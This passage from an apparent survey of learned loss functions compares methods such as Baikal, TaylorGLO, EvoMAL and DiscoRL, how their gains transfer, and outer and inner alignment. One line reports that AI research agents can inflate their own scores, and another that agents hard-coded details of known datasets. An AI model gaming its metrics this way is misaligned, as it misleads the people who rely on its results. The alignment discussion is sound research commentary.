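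| Search | Candidates or trials | What a trial involves |
|---|---|---|
| GLO | 11,120 | A tenth of a training run on small images |
| TaylorGLO | 448 | A shortened run on small images |
| POISE | 64 | Full training of a small language model on eight processors |
| Update rules from GPT-5.2 | 24 per generation in each subpopulation, for ten generations | 25 full runs, five in each of five environments |

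POISE needed so few candidates that it could train each one in full, which avoids the short trials that Morgan and Hougen found unreliable. The update-rule search took a lot of compute, with each generation running for about 30 hours on four processors, or roughly 1,200 processor-hours for ten generations. TaylorGLO shows that tuning a small set of coefficients does not need a language model.

An agent that sees its score after every attempt can also look for ways to inflate it, as Anthropic found with its automated researchers.

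Losses written by language models are usually the easiest to read. Goldie and colleagues rated them more readable than formulas distilled from networks, which often contain many unexplained constants. The language model also writes the explanation that comes with the code, and that explanation can be wrong. AV-GRPO's is wrong, as a reader can show with one line of algebra. A reader can't check LPG's meta-network this way, because it has about 200,000 parameters.

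## Whether the gains come from matching the metric

The usual argument for learned losses is that cross-entropy doesn't match the metric, so a search that scores losses by accuracy should find one that fits accuracy better. But a learned loss can also raise accuracy by regularising the network, which keeps it from fitting accidental details of the training data. Or the loss can be steeper, so that each update moves the weights further, as a higher learning rate would. Practitioners can already get both effects from cross-entropy by adjusting a few settings, so if the gains come from these effects, the search is mostly a compute-intensive way to tune training.

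Some earlier results suggest that the gains may not come from matching the metric. Meng and Pei's loss beat cross-entropy even though their search never used accuracy. In the AdaLFL experiments, a control that learned only the learning rate did better than a learned loss on three tasks.

### What Baikal does to a confident prediction

Baikal, the loss that GLO evolved on handwritten digits, is a good test case because its effect follows from its formula. Take one example with n classes and let p be the probability of the true class. Multiplied by n, the loss is 1/p minus the sum of log p_i over all classes. A small rise in the network's score for the true class raises log p at a rate of 1 − p and lowers the log of every other probability at a rate of p. The sum of logs therefore changes at a rate of 1 − np, and 1/p changes at a rate of 1 − 1/p. The slope is

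n × slope = (1 − 1/p) − (1 − np) = np − 1/p

which is zero at p = 1/√n. This gives the 0.71 and 0.32 already mentioned for two and ten classes, and 0.10 for a hundred. At the minimum the true class is still √n + 1 times as probable as each wrong one, so the predicted label stays right while the stated confidence falls.

The table compares how strongly the two losses push up the true class's score when there are ten classes. A negative number means that training lowers the score. Both columns leave out the division by n.

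| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Baikal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 99.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −7.9 |

The bottom rows fit Gonzalez and Miikkulainen's explanation that Baikal acts as an implicit regulariser, keeping the network from becoming too confident so that it overfits less. On the ten digits, Baikal discourages confidence much more strongly than their two-class graph suggests. They also found that Baikal's lead over cross-entropy grew as they cut the training data, as one would expect if it reduced overfitting.

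The second row fits the step-size explanation. An untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, and at that probability Baikal's slope is ten times that of cross-entropy. Training used a learning rate of 0.01 for both losses, so Baikal's first updates were about as large as cross-entropy's would have been at a learning rate of 0.1. This assumes that the code followed the published formulas, which divide both losses by n. Standard software does not divide cross-entropy by n, and if the baseline didn't either, the two losses started out equally steep.

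It is harder to argue that Baikal fits accuracy better. In one earlier two-class example it does, because cross-entropy was lower for the confident model B than for model A, although only A got every answer right. Baikal's mean is 1.67 for A and 2.53 for B, because B's extra confidence does not reduce the loss. Regularisation and metric matching can therefore overlap. But Baikal does not match accuracy closely, since its loss is 1.96 for a model that gives the true class a probability of 0.40 every time and is always wrong, and 2.81 for one that gives it 0.99 every time and is always right.

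Consistency theory also gives no reason to prefer either Baikal or cross-entropy. When the labels are uncertain, the probabilities that minimise Baikal still rank the classes from most to least likely, so an unrestricted network with unlimited data would choose the same labels under either loss. Any advantage must come from how real networks train on limited data.

### Flat minima and hidden learning rates

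One popular explanation for the gains is that learned losses lead training to flatter minima, which many researchers expect to work better on new data. In their work on TaylorGLO, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen shifted the weights of trained networks in random directions and measured how much performance fell. Small shifts did less damage to the network trained with a TaylorGLO loss than to the one trained with cross-entropy, which indicates that the TaylorGLO network was in a flatter minimum.

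Raymond repeated the test with EvoMAL. EvoMAL's losses produced flatter basins on AllCNN-C. On AlexNet, learned losses produced sharper basins than cross-entropy, yet EvoMAL still had the lower error rate. Flatness may come with a better loss, but it cannot be the general reason for the improvement.

Raymond then tested the learning-rate explanation by training AllCNN-C on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and with EvoMAL at a range of learning rates, with five runs at each. When the rate was too low, EvoMAL did much better because its losses compensated for the small steps. When the rate was too high, EvoMAL could also compensate, but some runs failed to converge. Near the best rate, its advantage was smaller but still consistent. A hidden change in learning rate therefore explains only part of the gain that a badly tuned comparison would show. The test covered one network and one dataset, and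 it varied only the learning rate, so regularisation was not tuned for cross-entropy.

The same effect can distort the search itself. EvoMAL's candidates scored far better than TaylorGLO's in the short trials on AllCNN-C and ResNet-18, but the fully trained networks were only slightly better. Raymond suggests that some of the losses mainly made the training steps larger, which helps in a short trial and matters less over a full run.

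Earlier studies had reported gains of up to five percentage points over cross-entropy. Raymond found such gains "very hard to obtain" after tuning the baseline's learning rate and training length, and concluded that part of the earlier improvement probably came from hidden tuning.

One of the TaylorGLO results supports this. Cutout is a regulariser that blanks out a random square of each training image. It raised AllCNN-C's accuracy by 0.6 points with the learned loss but lowered it by 0.5 points with cross-entropy. Extra regularisation normally helps a network that overfits, so the drop suggests that the cross-entropy network was undertrained. If it was, the learned loss had more to gain from faster training than from preventing overfitting. On the stronger Wide ResNet 16-8, Cutout helped with both losses, and the learned loss was ahead by 0.3 to 0.4 points with or without it.

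### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is a well-known remedy for overconfidence with standard cross-entropy. It replaces the target of 1 for the true class with 1 − ξ + ξ/n, and the target of 0 for each wrong class with ξ/n. With ten classes and ξ = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.91, so training lowers any higher probability. For the minimum to be at 0.32, as it is with Baikal, ξ would have to be 0.76, far above the values people normally use.

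Raymond derived a link between this technique and two of the losses that EvoMAL had found. After simplification, both have the form

φ₀ |log(φ₁ p)|

where p is again the probability of the true class. The factor φ₀ only scales the loss, so it acts as a learning rate. With φ₁ = 1 the rest is ordinary cross-entropy, so the search had rediscovered the standard loss. With φ₁ = 1.1 the minimum moves to p = 1/1.1, or 0.91, the same place as with label smoothing at ξ = 0.1. Raymond calls this form the absolute cross-entropy.

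The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the true class's score, with ten classes and the settings just given.

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | With label smoothing | Absolute cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.01 |

Raymond proves that label smoothing and the absolute cross-entropy behave alike at the start of training, when both raise the true class's probability, and near zero training error, when both lower it, but acknowledges that they differ in between. Even near zero training error, they match more in direction than in strength. When the true class's probability is 0.99, label smoothing pushes it down eight times as hard as the absolute cross-entropy does. The learned loss also changes direction abruptly at a probability of 0.91, and Raymond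 found that it often failed to converge early in training.

Raymond therefore designed a smooth replacement by hand, Sparse Label Smoothing. Let t be the smoothed target for the true class, such as 0.91. The loss is

−t log p − (1 − t) log((1 − p)/(n − 1))

Apart from a constant, this is two-class cross-entropy with all the wrong classes merged into one. Its slope with respect to the true class's score is p − t, as in ordinary label smoothing. But the sparse version sets no targets for individual wrong classes, whereas ordinary smoothing pulls each one toward a target of 0.01. The sparse version needs only the true class's probability, so the computation needed for the loss no longer grows with the number of classes, although the softmax still has to process all of them.

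On AlexNet and CIFAR-10, the sparse version trained as smoothly as ordinary label smoothing and grouped the images in much the same way inside the network. Raymond reports that its error rate was often 0.5% to 1% better. A person who knows what the search found can evidently write a cleaner loss with a single setting, ξ. But the similar groupings do not show how much label smoothing would recover of EvoMAL's lead over cross-entropy. Measuring that would require comparing final error rates, with ξ tuned as carefully as the learned coefficients.

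### When training starts to push back

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning*, analysed the same kind of behaviour over a whole training run. They derived a formula for how strongly a loss pulls the network toward full confidence in the right answer on an example, assuming that the wrong classes are equally probable. Cross-entropy and squared error always pull the network toward full confidence. Baikal and a TaylorGLO loss evolved for AllCNN-C do so strongly on examples the network has barely learned, but push it away from full confidence on examples it has learned well.

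They then applied the formula to 500 random training images in each epoch (one pass through the data) of a real run on CIFAR-10. Early on, the TaylorGLO loss pulled the prediction for every image toward its label, more strongly than cross-entropy did, but later it pushed most predictions away from their labels. The same loss therefore made large updates at the start and regularised afterwards. If an experiment controls for only one of these effects, any gain from the other will be attributed to the loss.

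They also proved that combining any TaylorGLO loss with any amount of label smoothing has the same effect as using some other TaylorGLO loss without smoothing. This is because smoothing replaces the label with a weighted average of the label and a constant, and a polynomial in that average is still a polynomial in the label. A TaylorGLO search can therefore find label smoothing on its own, though the theorem doesn't show that any particular search did.

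A further experiment in the same study supports the view that the gains come from matching the metric. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen replaced the search's usual score, validation accuracy, with accuracy under attack, where an attacker shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. As intended, networks trained with the new losses withstood such attacks better than those trained with the earlier TaylorGLO losses, and both withstood them better than networks trained with cross-entropy. On unaltered images, AllCNN-C was no more accurate with the new loss than with the earlier one, although its minimum was wider and flatter, which is another reason to doubt that flatness explains accuracy.

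### A separate loss for each metric

The best evidence for metric matching comes from image segmentation, where researchers judge the same pixel labels by several metrics. Li, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Auto Seg-Loss*, searched for a separate loss for each of six metrics and then scored every loss on all six. Two of them, mean IoU and boundary F1 (which scores only the outlines), were also targets in the AutoLoss-Zero experiments. The others are:

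- **Weighted IoU** is mean IoU with more weight on classes that cover more pixels.
- **Boundary IoU** counts only the pixels near the true outlines.
- **Mean accuracy** is the share of each class's pixels that the network labels correctly, averaged over classes.
- **Global accuracy** is the share of all pixels that it labels correctly.

These metrics rest on yes-or-no logic. IoU, for example, counts the pixels that are in the predicted area and the true one, then divides by the number that are in either. Li and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no predictions with probabilities, and the logical operations with

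a AND b → g(a) g(b)

a OR b → g(a) + g(b) − g(a) g(b)

where g is an adjustable curve that never falls and runs from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. When every prediction is exactly 0 or 1, the result equals the true metric whatever the shape of g. For predictions in between, the shape determines the gradient. The search tried different shapes, trained a small network briefly with each one, and scored it on the real metric. It took about eight hours on eight graphics processors.

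The table gives results for larger networks on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Bold marks the metric each loss was meant to improve.

| Training loss | Mean IoU | Weighted IoU | Boundary IoU | Boundary F1 | Mean accuracy | Global accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.7 | 91.3 | 70.6 | 65.3 | 87.3 | 95.2 |
| Searched for mean IoU | **81.0** | 92.1 | 73.4 | 68.9 | 88.2 | 95.7 |
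| Searched for weighted IoU | 80.0 | **91.9** | 75.1 | 65.7 | 89.2 | 95.4 |
| Searched for boundary IoU | 49.0 | 69.9 | **79.3** | 39.0 | 81.3 | 62.6 |
| Searched for boundary F1 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 7.4 | **74.8** | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Searched for mean accuracy | 69.8 | 85.9 | 72.9 | 35.6 | **92.7** | 91.3 |
| Searched for global accuracy | 79.7 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 64.4 | 89.0 | **95.5** |

On four of the six metrics, the best of these losses was the one searched for that metric. The loss searched for mean IoU scored highest on the other two, by about 0.2 points. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, each searched loss beat the other five on the metric it was searched for.

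Regularisation or a better step size would tend to raise all the scores together. The boundary losses did not do this. The loss for boundary F1 raised that metric by 9.5 points while global accuracy fell to 2.7%, a pattern that no learning rate for cross-entropy would produce. There was also some general benefit, since the loss for mean IoU beat cross-entropy on all six metrics on PASCAL VOC, although on Cityscapes it did not improve global accuracy or weighted IoU.

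The gain depends on how much the metric differs from cross-entropy. It was largest for the two boundary measures and only 0.3 points for global accuracy, which is ordinary classification accuracy applied to pixels. On Cityscapes, global accuracy rose by 0.07 points. Most of the disputed studies optimise plain accuracy, which cross-entropy evidently already matches closely.

A loss can sometimes be matched to a metric by hand, without a search. Cross-entropy with extra weight on rare classes, an old hand-made loss, reached a mean accuracy of 92.6 on PASCAL VOC, against 92.7 for the searched loss, and the two tied on Cityscapes. For boundary F1, the searched losses did better, reaching 74.8 on PASCAL VOC and 77.4 on Cityscapes, against 66.5 and 72.2 for the best loss designed by hand for that purpose.

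A close match to the metric is also not enough. When Li and colleagues skipped the search and used the straight line g(a) = a, mean IoU was only 47.0, compared with 78.7 for cross-entropy and 80.6 for a searched curve. Both the straight line and the searched curve equal the metric when the predictions are exactly 0 or 1, so the search helped by finding a loss that gradient descent could use, not by matching the metric more closely at those points.

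The study gives only one figure per loss, with no spread between runs, and the networks used training settings that other researchers had chosen for cross-entropy. The formulas also had the metric built in, which could account for much of the specialisation. AutoLoss-Zero avoids this last problem by starting from random formulas. When Li and colleagues used it to search for a loss for each segmentation metric, the results on boundary IoU were slightly worse than with Auto Seg-Loss but still much better than with the hand-made losses. Choosing losses by their score on a metric can therefore specialise them even when the metric isn't written into the formula.

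### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would run the same search twice, with the same family of losses and number of trials, scoring candidates by validation accuracy in one run and by validation cross-entropy in the other. A third group of networks would use ordinary cross-entropy, with the learning rate, its schedule and the amount of label smoothing tuned for as much computing time as each search used. TaylorGLO's search on handwritten digits used about as much computing time as 45 full runs with cross-entropy, enough to try nine learning rates at five levels of smoothing. The best loss or settings from each group would then be used to train new networks for a final comparison on untouched test data.

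If the losses chosen by accuracy performed best, the gains would come from matching the metric. If both searches did equally well and beat the tuned baseline, learned losses would be helping in some way that tuning the usual settings does not. If the tuned baseline did as well as both, the search would have been an indirect way to tune training.

*Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* comes closest to the first half of this test. It compares two rewards for its controller on CIFAR-10, lower cross-entropy and lower error rate, both measured on validation data. Rewarding lower cross-entropy already reduced the test error compared with a fixed loss, and rewarding a lower error rate reduced it further, which is direct evidence that the metric matters even for plain accuracy.

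The same study also found a benefit unrelated to the metric. When the reward was lower cross-entropy on the training data, training with the adjusted loss reached a lower value than minimising cross-entropy directly. In the main experiment, the method reduced the training error from 0.32% to 0.12%, and also reduced the test error. Regularisation usually worsens the fit to the training data, so the method must also have made optimisation easier.

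However, the study did not give the fixed loss an equal tuning budget, and its losses change during training, so the result may not apply to a finished formula. Raymond's learning-rate test covers part of the missing comparison, but EvoMAL's search uses both cross-entropy and the error rate, so the test cannot separate the effects of the two objectives. None of these studies ran the full experiment, which would also need a metric such as boundary F1 as well as accuracy, because the segmentation results suggest that the answer will differ between the two metrics.

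## Whether a learned loss works on new data and models

A search for a loss can take hundreds of training runs, so it is most worthwhile if people can reuse the result. Most of the gains described so far come from new networks of the same kind, trained on the dataset used in the search. They do not show how the loss would perform on other datasets or other kinds of network.

### How the outer loop overfits

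A network overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples. The outer loop can likewise overfit to anything it uses to score losses.

A candidate loss may score well only by chance, because the validation images happened to suit the network it trained. Or it may really be better, but only under the conditions of the search, such as its dataset, network architecture or short trial runs. For example, a loss that makes large early updates can outperform others in a 500-step trial but do worse than them over 100,000 steps, which is a case of short-horizon bias. The number of classes also matters. Baikal, for example, discourages confident predictions much more strongly with a hundred classes than with ten.

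Chance alone can produce a convincing lead. Suppose a network would classify 97% of all possible images correctly, and the search measures its accuracy on 5,000 of them. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 5,000) = 0.0024

or 0.24 percentage points. Now suppose the search tries 1,250 losses that are all equally good. If their sampling errors were independent, the luckiest would land about 3.3 standard errors too high on average. The search would credit it with an accuracy of 97.8%, 0.8 points better than it deserves.

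EvoMAL works at about this scale. Raymond and colleagues evolved 25 formulas for 50 generations, or 1,250 in total, and held back a tenth of the training images for validation (5,000 for CIFAR-10). Only about a quarter of the formulas reached a trial, which would lower the expected gain from luck to 0.7 points.

The real effect is even smaller, because all the candidates are scored on the same validation images. An unusually hard image lowers every score without changing the ranking, which depends only on images that one network gets right and another gets wrong. If any two networks differed in this way on 2% of the images, the luckiest of 1,250 candidates would score about 0.5 points above the average one. That is as large as many of the differences between learned losses and cross-entropy, and random variation between training runs adds to it.

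This kind of luck does not inflate the final result if researchers retrain with the chosen loss and test on data they have not used before. But it can make the search pick an ordinary loss over a better one.

### A search that mostly selected luck

In *EvoRank*, Patel and Patel (2026) found a search doing this. A language model repeatedly rewrote the loss for a system that ranks hotels, using data from the travel site Expedia. The ranking model consisted of decision trees instead of a neural network, but it also learns from the gradient of its loss. The search scored each candidate loss on about 1,600 validation queries. Patel and Patel then scored the winners again on 60,000 queries that the search had not used. Their main metric was discounted cumulative gain for the top ten hotels, rescaled so that a perfect order scores 1.

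The evolved losses improved steadily on the small set, but on the large set the best of them beat the loss the search started from by only 0.0002, which could easily be due to chance. Random search with the same budget did at least as well, and a standard ranking loss with carefully tuned settings did better than all of them.

This happened because the effects were smaller than the noise. Removing one component from a loss changed the score by 0.0005 to 0.008, usually less than 0.005, while the margin of error on the small set was 0.007 to 0.009. Patel and Patel also added expert knowledge to the prompt, which helped the search reach good scores sooner, and detailed diagnostic feedback, which made no measurable difference. Neither changed what carried over to the large set. Enlarging the validation set to 6,000 queries halved the noise and tripled the gain that carried over. Since noise shrinks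 with the square root of the number of queries, cutting the margin of error from 0.008 to 0.002 would take about 26,000 queries per candidate.

The same search worked when the language model could change the whole system, including the input features and the mix of models. About 70% of the gain remained on the large set, where all three runs beat the tuned standard model, the best scoring 0.4352 against 0.4296. Patel and Patel therefore suggest building one promising candidate by hand before any search, and going ahead only if its gain clearly exceeds the noise, which for them meant a gain at least 2.5 times the noise.

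The study covers one dataset from 2013, with three runs per condition. The dataset may also be a hard case for learned losses. When Patel and Patel trained on all the data, every loss they tried, including the standard one, scored within 0.001 of the others, so a search had little room to improve on the standard loss.

### From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100

Raymond and colleagues took losses found by searches on CIFAR-10 and used them unchanged to train the same kind of network on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs but ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images in each. For each method and network, they used the best loss from five searches. The table shows CIFAR-100 error rates averaged over five runs. ML³ is the neural-network loss, and "evolution only" is EvoMAL without its coefficient tuning.

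| Network | Cross-entropy | ML³ | TaylorGLO | Evolution only | EvoMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 52.6% | 77.4% | 55.4% | 53.3% | 53.2% |
| VGG-16 | 30.3% | 31.7% | 31.6% | 31.7% | 31.2% |
| AllCNN-C | 28.3% | 28.2% | 41.9% | 28.5% | 28.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 24.7% | 60.0% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 23.3% |
| PreResNet | 29.1% | 28.4% | 29.9% | 28.4% | 29.0% |
| Wide ResNet | 22.9% | 24.5% | 22.9% | 22.8% | 22.4% |
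| SqueezeNet | 31.8% | 34.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% | 31.7% |

EvoMAL beat cross-entropy on five of the seven networks, but only its gains on ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet are larger than the spread between runs. On VGG-16 it did worse than cross-entropy, also by more than that spread. The differences on the other four networks are too small to show which loss is better.

The results with AlexNet and VGG-16 are the best evidence of overfitting in the outer loop. With both networks, all four kinds of learned loss beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 but did worse than it on CIFAR-100. Raymond and colleagues conclude that the losses had probably overfitted to the dataset used to search for them.

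ML³ did worst, with an error rate of 60.0% on ResNet-18. The number of classes may be part of the reason. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.1 on CIFAR-10 but 0.01 on CIFAR-100. ML³'s outer loop resets the model after every step, so its loss network was trained mostly on predictions near 0.1. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ML³ transferred well to PreResNet and matched cross-entropy on AllCNN-C.

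Searching directly on the new dataset did not clearly improve results. With Wide ResNet, EvoMAL's error rate on CIFAR-100 was 22.8% when the search ran on CIFAR-100 and 22.4% when it reused a loss found on CIFAR-10. This comparison is biased towards the transferred loss, which was the best of five, while the 22.8% is an average over five searches. Still, the result suggests that reusing a loss can be worthwhile when a new search would take a lot of computation.

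All these tests changed the data but kept the same network. Morgan and Hougen's results suggest that a learned loss may not work as well on a different network, since the ranking of 30 losses on small networks barely predicted their ranking on a large one. The large network also trained for eight times as long, which may also have affected the ranking.

### Agents tested on hidden datasets

DiscoGen, the system that generates research tasks for language-model agents, makes transfer part of every task. In image classification, for example, an agent can run experiments on CIFAR-10, two collections of simple black-and-white images and a collection of flower images. Goldie and colleagues then test the agent's code on five other datasets, including CIFAR-100, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10 and photographs of cars. DiscoGen creates the test files only after the agent has finished, so the agent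 cannot tune its code to them.

Goldie and colleagues compared the three agents with an unmodified baseline, which is the standard code with nothing changed. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If one competitor's rating is higher than another's by a gap d, its expected chance of winning a comparison is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a gap of 400 points means a 91% chance. The table gives ratings on the datasets that the agents knew and on the hidden ones. Because many attempts produced no working code, Goldie and colleagues also repeated most of the single-component tasks until each agent had three valid solutions. The last two columns show those results.

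| | Valid attempts | Known datasets | Hidden datasets | Known, valid solutions only | Hidden, valid solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified baseline | – | 1129 | 1144 | 1080 | 1153 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.7% | 1031 | 998 | 1049 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 52.4% | 948 | 928 | 986 | 954 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 892 | 931 | 885 | 894 |

The baseline's rating rose overall relative to the agents' when the datasets changed. The shift was small across all tasks and clearer among valid solutions, where the baseline's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 grew from 31 points to 155, raising its expected chance of winning from 54% to 71%. GPT-OSS 120B also gained, so not every agent's work transferred badly. When the agents had to write every component at once, only 18% to 41% of attempts succeeded, and the baseline's rating fell slightly. Those ratings have wide margins of error because so few solutions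 were valid.

Goldie and colleagues found some crude overfitting, where code often failed because the agent had hard-coded details of the known datasets, such as the size of the data. More subtly, the algorithms that scored highest on the known datasets generally transferred poorly. The language-modelling loss with a margin, which transferred well, had been good on the known datasets but not the best.

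These ratings also cover optimisers, network architectures and other components, so they don't isolate losses. The three models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. But the datasets would still need to be hidden from a stronger agent, because a better search can also find more ways to fit the data it uses.

### DiscoRL in new environments

DiscoRL's results are much more encouraging. After learning the Disco57 rule on Atari games, Oh and colleagues used it unchanged to train new agents on two other collections: ProcGen, whose games generate new levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in 3D worlds. They then added both collections to the search and learned a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on three environments that neither search had used: Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a dungeon game drawn in text; and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

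Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL performed well in unfamiliar environments with radically different observations and actions. It matched or beat the best existing methods on their benchmarks. It also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more training data than the agents in the search. The CIFAR-100 test of image-classification losses did not involve so large a change.

This is partly because the rule, like that of the earlier system LPG, does not use the picture on the screen. Performance also improved as the search used more experience and more environments, and as those environments became more diverse and complex. LPG had shown the same trend with toy environments.

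These are the developers' own tests, but they have released Disco103, so other researchers can try it on problems its designers did not choose.

### A learned rule with a learning partner

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 on multi-agent tasks against MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. The search that produced Disco103 had used only agents that learn alone. When a partner is also learning, its behaviour keeps changing, so the same action can have different results as training goes on.

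In the first tests, on three simple games with moving particles, Disco103 had a lower average score than MAPPO in all 24 comparisons. Later experiments were longer and more varied, with 12 training runs for each method. The table shows their results with the partner from training and with ten unfamiliar partners. "Gain" is the improvement over an untrained agent or team.

| Task and measure | MAPPO | Disco103 |
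|---|---|---|
| Flocking in wind: gain with training partner | 1.46 | 1.45 |
| Flocking in wind: gain with unfamiliar partners | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Navigation: score with training partner | 1.74 | 1.83 |
| Navigation: gain with unfamiliar partners | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| Navigation: tasks completed with training partner | 94.5% | 67.7% |
| Navigation: tasks completed with unfamiliar partners | 95.0% | 46.1% |
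| Overcooked: score with training partner | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| Overcooked: score with unfamiliar partners | 3.0 | 10.0 |

The most favourable case is Flocking, where Disco103 did as well as MAPPO with its own partner, and its agents improved about three times as much with unfamiliar partners.

In navigation, Disco103 scored far lower after 131,000 steps but slightly higher after a million. Yet it completed far fewer tasks, because completion requires both agents to be at their goals at the same time. Luo and Li found that Disco103's teams tended to settle for positions that only reduced the distance to the goals.

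Overcooked is a game in which two cooks deliver soup from a small kitchen. MAPPO's teams worked well together but learned fixed routes that got in the way of other partners. MAPPO's agents and unfamiliar partners collided or blocked each other in 28% of time steps, compared with 13% for Disco103, which explains Disco103's higher score. However, both methods' agents had scored about 13 points with the same partners before any training. Training therefore lowered both methods' scores with unfamiliar partners, but it lowered Disco103's by less.

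Poor settings probably don't explain Disco103's weaknesses. Luo and Li tried nine combinations of learning rate and randomness in flocking and navigation, and the best ones barely improved on the defaults. One set of the agent's predictions also stayed almost uniform, so it carried little information about what would happen next. Luo and Li attribute this to the partner's changing behaviour. When they removed that part of the loss, the agents' choices became less varied, so the predictions still had some use.

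So a rule from single-player games can still teach agents to cooperate, but it has no consistent advantage over a hand-designed algorithm there.

### Which features go with transfer

The evidence is strongest that training on varied tasks helps. Besides DiscoRL and LPG, it includes an experiment in which Goldie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the prompt for a DeepSeek-V3.2 agent 30 times. When Claude could learn from one, five, ten and 30 DiscoGen tasks, the agent's Elo rating on hidden datasets was 965, 978, 991 and 1067 respectively. On kinds of problem that Claude had never tuned the prompt for, the rating rose from 983 to 1024 as the number of tasks grew. Ratings on the known datasets showed no such trend. The prompt tuned on a single task was mostly advice about one video game.

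That experiment improved a prompt, and the DiscoRL results concern rules for reinforcement learning, so applying either to ordinary classification losses is still an extrapolation. DiscoRL's larger searches also changed several things at once, so they do not show whether the number of environments, their diversity or the additional experience mattered most. EvoMAL's searches used one dataset at a time, and Raymond and colleagues did not test whether searching on several would have prevented the failures on AlexNet and VGG-16.

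The evidence that simple formulas transfer better is weaker. In the CIFAR-100 table, the neural loss did worse than cross-entropy on five of seven networks, while EvoMAL's formulas never did much worse. Among EvoMAL's formulas, the simpler ones usually did better. But TaylorGLO's polynomial, which has only eight adjustable numbers, raised the error rate on AllCNN-C from 28.3% to 41.9%, and DiscoRL's rule transfers widely even though it is a neural network. Plausibly, a simple formula is less likely to overfit, so a flexible loss has more need to be learned on varied tasks.

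Requiring a simple formula can also rule out a good algorithm. Goldie and colleagues compared search methods for reinforcement learning and found that formulas worked poorly for algorithms that have many inputs or a memory of earlier steps.

Longer training during the search has the least direct support. Short trials can mislead a search, as some of EvoMAL's did. DiscoRL trained its agents for hundreds of millions of steps per game during the search, but it also used many environments, so its success can't be credited to longer training. Akhmedova and Körber's fairly long trials produced only one loss in five that beat cross-entropy on average. None of these studies varied only the length of the trials and then tested the chosen losses on a new dataset.

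## Whether a learned objective keeps to the intended goal

A learned loss can raise its target metric on new datasets and still train a model that doesn't serve the designers' purpose. Transfer tests don't detect this failure because they only measure the metric. For example, the loss that AutoLoss-Zero evolved for boundary F1 raised that metric but greatly reduced mean IoU.

### Outer and inner alignment

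The goal can get lost at three points between the designers and the trained model.

| Link | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal to metric | The metric leaves out something important | A model that calls every patient healthy is 99% accurate |
| Metric to learned loss | The loss does well in the search for reasons that do not hold elsewhere | Losses for AlexNet that beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100 |
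| Learned loss to trained model | The model has a low loss in training but behaves differently afterwards | An agent that learned to look for red things instead of doors |

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching a door in training mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, so training cannot separate the two aims. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

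Hubinger and colleagues use the term "base objective" for the objective that training follows. **Outer alignment** is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intend. A trained model may itself search through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimiser, and **inner alignment** is the problem of making its internal objective match the base objective.

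A person chooses the base objective when training with cross-entropy, but in loss function learning a person chooses only M, and the base objective is the learned loss L_φ. Outer alignment therefore requires M to match the goal and minimising L_φ to improve M. Hubinger and colleagues call this meta-optimisation but set it aside because they are interested in optimisation that arises inside a model.

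Still, the outer loop has much the same problem as ordinary training in the red-door example. It selects a loss by its results on the search tasks, and many losses could give the same results there but different ones elsewhere. The learned loss is at least easier to examine, because anyone can calculate L_φ for any output, whereas a mesa-optimiser's objective is hidden in the network's weights.

Inner alignment in this strict sense does not apply to most models in the loss-learning literature. An image classifier is produced by optimisation, but it does not usually optimise anything itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle only because a person designed it to. For a classifier, the gap between the loss and the model is the ordinary problem of generalisation. Inner alignment matters more for agents that plan.

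### Turner's objection

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks that a loss does not have to match the goal. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner describes a common plan to capture what people want in a loss function, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that loss. Turner argues that the plan demands too much, because nobody needs a loss that a clever agent could safely pursue to the limit, and writing one may be harder than the rest of alignment. A loss is a tool for shaping a network, so even a loss that looks odd might produce a good network.

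The mathematics of training supports part of this argument. The loss changes the weights only through its gradient, and a trained classifier doesn't calculate its loss when it labels a photograph. Training therefore doesn't require the network to represent the loss, let alone pursue it.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner similarly argues that reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce a reward optimiser. Turner would call an agent that receives a reward for eating pizza a reward optimiser if it reliably preferred the reward without the pizza to the pizza without the reward. Turner later added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, in which the agent does not plan with a model of its environment.

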